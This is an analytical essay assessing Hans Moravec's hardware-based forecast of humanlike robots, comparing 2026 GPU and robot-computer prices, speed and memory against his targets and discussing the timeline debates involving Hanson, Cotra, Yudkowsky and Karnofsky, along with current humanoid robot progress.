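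Two other series help separate price from speed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured 16-bit speed per chip regardless of price, and found that special number formats and circuits had brought gains beyond that trend. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 throughout, for chips designed for machine learning or used to train large AI models. Our World in Data cautions that real training may run faster than these figures suggest, because it typically uses lower precision.

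Moravec's date depended on a doubling every 14 to 20 months. Only the estimate for 2023 to 2025 comes close, at just over 20 months, but it covers data-centre chips.

Consumer graphics cards have done much worse lately. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, released in October 2022 for $1,599, can do about 83 trillion FP32 operations per second. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025 for $1,999, can do 105 trillion. After inflation, FP32 speed per dollar rose by only 8 percent in those 27 months. NVIDIA advertises 2.5 times as much "AI" speed for the newer card, but it counts four-bit operations for that card and eight-bit operations for the older one. Adjusted for that difference, the gain in speed is 27 percent, the same as at FP32.

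Card prices then rose from a low in November 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). By September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $4,999, and cards of its generation were on average about 60 percent above their list prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that in mid-November the cheapest at Newegg, a large American online shop, was $6,599. At that price an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about a third of the FP32 speed it bought when the RTX 4090 came out four years earlier. The RTX 5090 is an extreme case because supplies were short, but TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35 percent in three months.

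### What the budget buys in 2026

The table compares machines on sale in 2026 with the speed target. The fifth column shows the speed that $2,100 buys at each machine's price. The desktop computer's price is from August 2026, and the robot computer's is from July 2026. No machine in the table comes close to the memory target.

| Machine and measure | Price | Memory | Peak operations per second | Speed at the budget | Speed target met? | First met |
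|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor, general benchmark | About the budget | Varies | Not applicable | 3.5 × 10^12 to 10^13 (estimate) | No | Not yet |
| Desktop computer with RTX 5090, FP32 | $4,390 | 32 GB on the card | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^13 | No, half | Not yet |
| The same computer, FP4 | $4,390 | 32 GB on the card | 1.7 × 10^15 | 8.0 × 10^14 | Yes | About 2018, with 8-bit numbers |
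| Jetson AGX Thor robot computer, FP4 | $5,499 | 128 GB | 1.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^14 | Yes | About 2022, with 8-bit numbers |

### Desktop processors

The figure for desktop processors is extrapolated from the extended MIPS series, in which $1,000 bought roughly 630,000 MIPS in 2014. Grace's price of $3 for a billion FLOP/s converts, by her method, to almost exactly the same number of MIPS, so the starting point seems sound. If price-performance then improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years, as AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017, $1,000 buys between 3.5 million and 10 million MIPS in 2026, which is 10 to 28 times too little. If the series uses 2014 dollars rather than 1997 dollars, the MIPS figures should be about 50% higher, but still too low.

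A rough calculation from clock speed suggests that even this is generous. A desktop processor with 16 cores running at 5 GHz goes through 8 × 10^10 clock cycles per second across all its cores, so each core would have to complete 1,250 instructions per cycle to reach 100 million MIPS. A very good core might complete eight at its best, for a total of 640,000 MIPS. Moravec's MIPS measure useful work relative to a VAX, not literal instructions, so the two estimates need not agree. But a benchmark would have to favor this processor heavily to rate it at 100 million MIPS.

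Processors can also apply one instruction to many numbers at once. If each core does 64 FP32 operations per cycle, as the best desktop designs allow, the same processor peaks at about 5 × 10^12 operations per second. The RTX 5090 does 20 times as many, so general-purpose processors lag graphics chips even when the work suits both.

On the measure closest to the one Moravec used, the forecast will almost certainly fail. Processor price-performance still needs to double 3.3 to 4.8 times to reach the threshold, and it would have to double every eight to eleven months to get there before 2030. At AI Impacts' rate, it would reach the threshold between 2036 and 2049.

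Moravec's own data could have produced a better forecast. Price-performance doubled about 15 or 16 times in the 29 years from 1997, when it was 119 MIPS per $1,000, to the estimate for 2026. That is one doubling every 21 to 24 months, which is closer to the average since ENIAC, 22 months, than to the faster rates of the 1980s and 1990s.

### Graphics cards at FP32

The RTX 5090 is the first consumer card to reach 10^14 FP32 operations per second. It has 21,760 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2.41 GHz, for a total of 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second. Its list price in January 2025 was $1,999, which is $20 more than Moravec's entire budget, and that budget also had to cover a processor, main memory and a power supply.

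FP32 price-performance reached the target somewhat earlier if only the graphics cards are counted, although Moravec's table prices whole machines. The RTX 4060 Ti of May 2023 does 2.2 × 10^13 operations per second, and its list price was $399, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026). The budget at the time, about $1,900, would have paid for four of these cards and most of a fifth, which together just exceed 10^14 operations per second.

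Complete computers have not met the target. In August 2026, Windows Central (2026) found an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,390, less than shops were charging for the card alone. At that price the budget buys 5.0 × 10^13 operations per second, half the target. If performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI measured for 2006 to 2021, FP32 performance would reach the target in early 2029, just within Moravec's deadline. That assumes prices start falling at their old rate immediately, but they rose steeply in the three months after August. Missing the deadline therefore looks more likely, though a quick end to the shortage could change that.

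The conversion between instructions and FLOP/s matters more here than for any other measure. If 100 million MIPS is equivalent to only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the HP desktop easily meets the target, and so did much older machines. NVIDIA's RTX 3080 came within about one percent of that speed in September 2020. Its list price of $699 left more than $900 of the budget for the rest of the computer, although shortages soon pushed shop prices far above the list price. With this conversion, Moravec's graph was right almost to the year. Whether FP32 hardware arrived in 2020 or has still not arrived depends on a factor of three in a conversion that he had no need to specify in 1997.

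The easier target, 3 × 10^13, also has a weakness, because FP32 figures are peak speeds, while Moravec's MIPS figures are based on benchmarks. A program that gets only a third of the peak speed from an RTX 3080 would need another 1.6 doublings to reach that target.

### Low precision and robot computers

The target is easy to meet with shorter numbers. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit (FP4) operations per second. That "sparse" figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip if a program's data have the right pattern. Without them, the rate is half that, about 1.7 × 10^15, and the HP desktop delivers eight times the target per budget.

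A buyer doesn't need the flagship. The RTX 5050, the cheapest card of the same generation, does about 2 × 10^14 FP4 operations per second without the speedup from sparsity. TechSpot reported that it cost $420 in the United States in October 2026, after rising 35 percent in one month. That leaves about $1,700 for the rest of the computer.

Low-precision hardware met the target before the 2020s began. In October 2018, NVIDIA started selling the RTX 2070, whose AI circuits could do about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second on eight-bit whole numbers. Its list price was $499, less than a third of the budget. Moravec could count this as an early success, but only for programs that work with eight-bit numbers and consist mostly of large, regular multiplications, as many neural networks do. The benchmarks behind his curve were not programs of this kind, so this measure tests a narrower claim than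 his forecast.

NVIDIA also sells computers for robots under the name Jetson. It released the Jetson Thor in August 2025, and early customers included Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure (NVIDIA, 2025). Thor has 128 GB of memory, and NVIDIA rates it at up to 2,070 trillion FP4 operations per second. *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders* specifies that this figure, too, is for sparse computation, and gives the power as 40 to 130 watts. The RTX 5090 alone can draw 575 watts, without the rest of the computer, so Thor is far more practical for a battery-powered robot.

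The developer kit, a complete small computer, cost $3,499 at launch. NVIDIA raised the price to $5,499 in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, so one kit now costs 2.6 times the budget. It still performs four times as many FP4 operations per dollar as the target requires, after halving the sparse figure. But its 2,560 general arithmetic units perform only about 8 × 10^12 FP32 operations per second, a twelfth of the target even before accounting for price.

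Thor's predecessor, Orin, introduced by NVIDIA in 2022, was the first of these robot computers to meet the low-precision target within the budget. NVIDIA credits Thor with 7.5 times as much AI computing as Orin, so Orin does about 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^14 without the sparse bonus. Part of that difference arises because Thor's figure is for four-bit operations and Orin's is for eight-bit ones. Orin's 64 GB module cost $1,599 until July 2026, when the price rose to $2,999.

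These module prices apply to orders of at least a thousand, and each module still needs a circuit board to connect it to cameras and motors. A robot maker can buy in bulk and supply the boards more easily than a household can. Someone who wants a single cheap computer can buy the smallest kit, the Orin Nano Super, which NVIDIA rated at 67 trillion operations per second and sold for $249. It has cost $399 since July. One kit falls short of the target, but five exceed it even at half the advertised speed, and together they cost less than the budget.

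For low-precision computing, the forecast has come true, first in ordinary computers and then in ones small and energy-efficient enough to put in a robot. It still holds after price rises of 50 to 100 percent, because the hardware had already passed the target by a wide margin.

### Memory

Every machine has too little memory, by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The table shows how much memory the whole budget would buy. Prices for desktop memory sold separately are rounded. About $3 per gigabyte was typical in mid-2025, and Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that memory prices had risen 500 percent in a year, which would bring the price to about $18 per gigabyte.

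| What the budget buys | Gigabytes | Times too small | Doublings still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose desktop memory, 2025 | 670 | 150 | 7.2 |
| Loose desktop memory, 2026 | 120 | 860 | 9.7 |
| Jetson Thor kits, before July 2026 | 76 | 1,300 | 10.4 |
| Jetson Thor kits, after July 2026 | 49 | 2,000 | 11.0 |

The rows for loose memory are too favourable to the forecast because they leave no money for a computer. Even with the whole budget spent on memory, buying 100,000 gigabytes for $2,100 would require a price of about two cents per gigabyte. The shortage alone set memory back 2.6 doublings in one year, but memory was already far behind the forecast when the shortage began.

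In 1997, memory was 22.1 doublings short of Moravec's target, and the Thor kit at its 2026 price is 11 doublings closer. At that pace, the other half would take another 29 years, until about 2055. Memory cannot realistically reach the target by 2030, whatever happens to prices.

Machines also now have much less memory relative to their speed. Moravec's targets call for one byte per instruction per second, and the Gateway had one for every five or six. The RTX 5090 has one byte of memory for every 3,300 FP32 operations per second, and Thor has one for every 8,000 FP4 operations per second. Disks could hold 10^14 bytes much more cheaply, but Moravec wanted memory that a machine can read through in about a second. Five 20-terabyte hard disks, each reading 250 megabytes per second, would take 22 hours.

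How much this failure matters depends on whether a humanlike robot needs a byte for every synapse, which was the roughest assumption behind the target. Programs that run on robots today use far less memory. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model for Thor that interprets what a robot sees and generates its actions, has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). At two bytes each, they take up 8 GB, a sixteenth of Thor's memory. Nobody claims this model is humanlike, so it doesn't show that 128 GB would be enough for a program that is.

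For now, robot computers are moving away from the memory target. Thor modules came with 64 or 128 GB until NVIDIA announced cheaper versions in 2026, as ServeTheHome reported. The smallest of these, the T2000, has only 16 GB, about a six-thousandth of what Moravec thought a humanlike robot would need. Its rated speed of 400 trillion FP4 operations per second is four times his target, or twice the target if the rating assumes sparsity. Connect Tech (2026), which sells Jetson hardware, advises robot makers to buy no more memory than their programs need, because memory prices had risen by more than half in a single quarter.

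## From sufficient hardware to a working robot

Robot computers on sale in 2026 exceed Moravec's speed target, at least when they calculate with four-bit numbers, but nobody sells a humanlike robot. Knowing when the hardware will arrive is little help in predicting when the robot will, unless a lack of computing power is what holds robots back. Moravec thought it was, based mainly on the history of AI research.

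### Did computing power set the pace?

Moravec listed what robot vision programs could do at different computing speeds. At 1 MIPS they could track a white line, at 10 MIPS a complex patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS a road. At 1,000 MIPS they could build a rough three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find an object in clutter, because existing programs could do this in about an hour at 10 MIPS. At a thousand times the speed, they would take under four seconds.

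The computing speeds Moravec lists for different robot tasks are less precise than they look. He lists 100 MIPS for following roads, but in 1995 a vehicle called Navlab V drove itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States. According to Moravec, it used a 25-MIPS laptop.

Chess is better evidence because it is almost a natural experiment. Most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, but computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. In forty years chess programs went from terrible play to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Progress in other fields sped up once they also had faster computers. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a caption to one of his charts, puts the power available to a single AI program at 1,000 MIPS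 by 2000. By then, mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were driving across the country.

Computer chess is good evidence that too little computing power can hold a field back, but weaker evidence that more power is enough, because chess suits fast computers unusually well. A program that looks further ahead generally plays better, and the short, exact rules give it a list of legal moves, which a robot loading a dishwasher doesn't have.

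### Hanson's and Duch's objections

Hanson asked in 1998 whose computing power was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he wrote, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly all researchers and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would have multiplied their power by 100, putting them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that each remaining researcher would still have ten times as much money, because a tenth of the funding would be shared among a hundredth of the researchers.

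Moravec then wrote a simple model in which ordinary computers double in power every year and are fast enough for full AI in year 20. A researcher and a baseline computer each cost $100,000 a year. Each time the funder doubles the computing power per researcher, the hardware for full AI arrives one year earlier. The last column below, which Moravec did not calculate, is the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

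| Researchers | Power of each computer | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Baseline | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | 140 |

He left out the salaries the funder saves, but spending those on computers too would bring each date forward by at most a year. The amount of research matters much more. If full AI takes 20,000 researcher-years of trial and error, ten people would need 2,000 years, however good their computers were. AI arrives only when both the hardware and the research are ready, so a hardware forecast gives the earliest possible date.

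Hanson thought the model needed to include how many trials AI requires, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on people and machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all AI research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec argued that research could not be compressed like this because many contributions depend on luck. His view is sensible, but it means that the pace of progress depends on more than computing power.

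Hanson's other objection, that many AI problems depend on how much a program knows, turned out to be the more important one for robots. Moravec replied that human intuition is mostly unconscious and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether researchers would gather those terabytes as quickly as hardware improved. Moravec never answered directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data than anyone had yet done or collected, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

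Duch said that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second, "and not much came out of it". He thought speed alone would not solve problems such as representing complex knowledge, acquiring common sense, or dealing with time and space. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, and computers had been short of human brainpower by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison supports Moravec's view that scale is necessary, but Duch had already accepted that and had denied only that scale was sufficient.

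Duch also mentioned Go as a game much harder than chess. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo used a great deal of computing power, but it also used neural networks that learned to judge positions, which Deep Blue did not have. Both sides of the argument could therefore reasonably cite the result as support.

### The robots Moravec expected by 2010

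Moravec expected robots to advance in stages from following lines to thinking like people. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with abilities like those of a more advanced animal than the last. The table combines the dates from that essay with the speeds from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

| Comparable animal | New ability | MIPS needed | Date given in 1991 |
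|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Does almost any simple chore it has a program for | 5,000 | 2000–2010 |
| Mouse | Learns from success and failure | 100,000 | 2010–2020 |
| Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation | 5 million | 2020–2030 |
| Human | Reasons and generalises | 100 million | 2030–2040 |

*Rise of the Robots* predicted lizard-like robots for 2010 and humanlike ones for 2040. The 2010 machines would be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

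Computers powerful enough for Moravec's first generation of robots arrived on time. By 2008 home computers ran at about 10,000 MIPS, twice what he had thought necessary in 2000, but the robots had not arrived. The best-known household robot was iRobot's Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that, in Moravec's description, moved randomly, sensed only immediate obstacles and could get trapped in clutter. His own company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. They pulled loads through warehouses and factories, using about 5,000 MIPS to follow routes a person had shown them once. This was an advance on following buried wires, but each robot did only one job.

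Moravec could have answered that the hardware was not quite good enough, because his requirement kept rising. He put the requirement for the first generation at about 1,000 MIPS in 1991, 5,000 in 2000, 10,000 in 2003, and 20,000 in the 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*. He also changed the date he expected these robots, from 2010 to "perhaps by 2020" in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), and back to 2010 in the 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*.

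That defence no longer works, because by the earlier estimate from processor prices, Moravec's budget buys between 3.5 million and 10 million MIPS in 2026, at least 175 times his highest requirement for a lizard-like robot. If computing power had been the only obstacle, robots that do almost any simple chore would have been common for years.

A second argument for Moravec's predicted date for humanlike robots doesn't use the price of computers. He wrote in 2003 that animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and that robots had covered similar ground in about 20. At that pace, ten million times faster than evolution, engineers would cover the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in 35 years, by 2038. This assumes that whatever took evolution a long time is also hard for engineers, and that the robots of 2003 matched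 a guppy. Moravec judged that match largely by computing power, so this argument isn't fully independent of the one based on hardware.

### Running a robot's brain and training it

*Forecasting Transformative AI* describes two ways to get a computer to do a task. A programmer can write exact instructions, or the computer can learn by trial and error, which today usually means training a neural network. Training requires running the network an enormous number of times and adjusting it along the way. Each use of the trained network takes far less computing than training it.

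Moravec noted that robot programs had been coded by hand when they filled a few hundred thousand bytes, but that most of their content came from examples once they reached tens of millions. Animals have to learn individually, but a manufacturer can train one program and copy it into every robot. He imagined a factory computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's, which would perform 10^17 operations per second if the robot's computer met his target of 10^14.

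A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second, the speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough, performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. The factory's computer would perform that many in four months, so Moravec's factor of 1,000 is reasonable if a machine learns as efficiently as a person.

By published estimates, training the largest language models had taken more than 10^26 operations by 2025, which would take Moravec's factory over 30 years. Doing the same work in three months requires over 100,000 times the computing power of his robot's computer.

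Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this difference in 2020. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She didn't know how much computing that would take, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. According to Epoch AI, one anchor is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, and another is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. For three more, she assumed a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain, and estimated the computing needed to train it from how the needs of existing networks grow with size.

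Those three differ in how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A robot learning to walk gets feedback within seconds, because it falls over, but one learning to run a household may not get any for weeks, so each lesson takes far more computing. The totals below come from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and the last column shows how long each would take on Moravec's factory computer.

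| Cotra's anchor | Operations to train | Time at 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3,200 years |
| Neural network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 32 million years |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 10^34 | 3.2 billion years |
| Neural network, slow feedback | 10^37 | 3.2 trillion years |

Cotra's figure for a human lifetime is 10,000 times the 10^24 calculated above. The difference presumably allows for machines that learn less efficiently than people, since the brain does not account for it.

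Predicting when a program can be trained, rather than when it can be run, also changes the budget. A manufacturer trains a program once, so a $1 billion training run adds only $100 to the price of each robot if the company sells ten million. The forecast should therefore use what the richest developer will spend on training, not what a household will pay for a robot. Cotra projected this spending along with the price of computing, and assumed that better methods would steadily reduce the training required. Her report gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to the blog post *Biological Anchors*.

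### Can anyone date AI from the size of a brain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks forecasts of this kind don't work. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988, in which Moravec has just predicted strong AI for about 2010 and Yudkowsky tells him what is wrong with the prediction. The date of AI, he argues, depends on three things:

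- how much computing power is available, which one can plot on a graph
- how quickly people learn about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge, about which we know almost nothing

The forecast fails if any one of these is unknown. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would not predict the date of the disaster, because nobody knows today's minimum.

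Yudkowsky also doubts that the brain's computing power is a natural target. Neurons can perform only about 100 serial steps in the time it takes to recognise something, so the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A fast chip can replace many parallel steps with a few serial ones, and he is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs less computing than a brain uses. A less skilled designer might need far more. On this view, Moravec's 10^14 is only one possible requirement, and we don't know how the requirement changes with the designer's skill.

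The general argument is strong, but Moravec is a poor example of someone who ignored it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In the section heading, he predicted human equivalence in 40 years, which means about 2028. Yudkowsky treated the supercomputer date as a prediction of AI. He also says supercomputers reached the required 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, but IBM's Blue Gene/L was already more than 25 times that fast by late 2005.

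He applies the same criticism to Cotra. Her method assumes that a large enough network, trained in roughly the current way, would reach human-level intelligence. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would soon stop helping. Later language models have far surpassed GPT-3, but developers changed the training as well as the size, so this progress doesn't directly test his suspicion. It does make Cotra's broader assumption look more plausible than it did in 2021.

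Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argues that such an estimate is useful as a limit, because by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls this a "soft upper bound" and quotes Cotra's warning that her model estimates when the computing becomes affordable, not when AI arrives. She expected the model to be too optimistic in the short run, because data or testing might cause delays, and too pessimistic in the long run, because people might find another method.

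Yudkowsky had also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years, and that some people who had read the same report estimated 15 or less. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he took to mean 2010 to 2020, was impressively good compared with the common view that AI was too distant to think about.

Karnofsky's defence is persuasive for AI in general, but it works poorly for robots. The date when developers can afford the computing is an upper bound only if they can get everything else they need by then. Companies training household robots have no record of hands doing housework comparable to the internet text that developers of language models can start with.

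### What humanoid robots do on board

The leading robot programs already run on computers that fit inside a robot. In February 2025, the Californian company Figure announced Helix, a control program that runs entirely on the robot's own graphics chips. A network with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. If the large network processes 500 pieces of image and text on each pass, with two operations per parameter for each piece, then at eight passes a second it does about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, a little over half of Moravec's target.

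Other developers leave some of the work to a data centre. In the first version of Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind presented in March 2025, the large model ran remotely and a small component on the robot turned its output into movements. A later version runs entirely on the robot. Splitting the work lets many robots share one expensive computer, which avoids Moravec's $1,000 budget, but each robot then depends on its connection.

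Some robots also depend on human operators. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have operators guide it by remote control through chores it had not learned. Joanna Stern tried one for the *Wall Street Journal*, and an operator controlled it in every task she saw. The robot took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

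In that test, a person was already controlling the robot remotely, so more computing power could not have made it much smarter. The slowness must have come from the hands, the sensors, the controls or the connection.

Robots working without an operator have had mixed results. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its program π0.5 on wheeled robots with two arms, in homes that were not in its training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in tasks lasting ten minutes or more, though they still made mistakes. They did better in new homes when the training data covered more homes, and with about 100 homes they came close to a version trained in the test home itself. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, scored only 26 percent, even with credit for partly finished work. Simulated robots don't have worn motors or dirty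 cameras, so real homes may be harder still.

### Hands, data and reliability

Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that arms and other mechanisms good enough for manual work already existed, and that only the artificial brain was missing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, takes nearly the opposite view in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and that people rely on them more than they realise. In an experiment he describes, a woman who normally lit a match in seven seconds took about four times as long after her fingertips were numbed, though she could still see and move as usual.

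Companies mostly train humanoids on video of people working or on recordings of remote-controlled robots, and neither contains much information about touch. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture the right data, and that nobody yet knows how to do this for touch. If he is right, faster computers will only speed up learning from recordings that lack the necessary touch data.

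People who expect learning at scale to work can point out that remote operators do many chores using only cameras, so a robot can do them without a good sense of touch. Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It found that its models improved predictably with more data and computing, much as language models had. This is encouraging, but the company has a product to sell, and steady improvement on the tasks it measured doesn't show whether robots will ever be able to do fine work by sight.

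The amount of data is a problem even if cameras are enough. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI's recordings add up to 31 years. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting enough recordings to match that reading time would take about 1,700 more years, or about eleven if the rate doubled every year. Robots may need less data because their programs can start from models that already understand images and language, but the calculation gives a rough idea of the scale of the knowledge-gathering problem Hanson raised. Data collection can grow exponentially, as hardware did, but only if somebody pays for the robots and operators.

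Batteries limit a robot's computer as well as its motors. In 1991 Moravec reported that lead-acid batteries able to drive a mobile robot for a day made up a third of its weight, and he hoped lithium batteries would weigh a quarter as much. Figure says the battery in its 2025 model stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts about five hours, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. A robot computer such as NVIDIA's Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts, would use between 9 and 28 percent of that. A desktop graphics card drawing 575 watts would empty the battery in four hours even if the robot didn't move.

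Reliability may take the longest to solve. Moravec found that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They would forgive one failure in six months. A household robot that does 20 chores a day does about 3,600 in six months, so to fail only once it would have to succeed 99.97 percent of the time. If each chore has ten steps and the robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it fails at about two chores a day.

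More computing power can help make robots reliable, since a robot can compare more possible movements or practise longer in simulation. But engineers achieve high reliability mostly by fixing the most common failure, waiting for the next one to appear, and fixing that too, which takes time in real buildings. Moravec observed in 2000 that commercial mobile robots tended to use techniques about ten years after they first worked in the laboratory. With the same delay, the methods researchers demonstrated in strangers' kitchens in 2025 would be ready for customers in about 2035.
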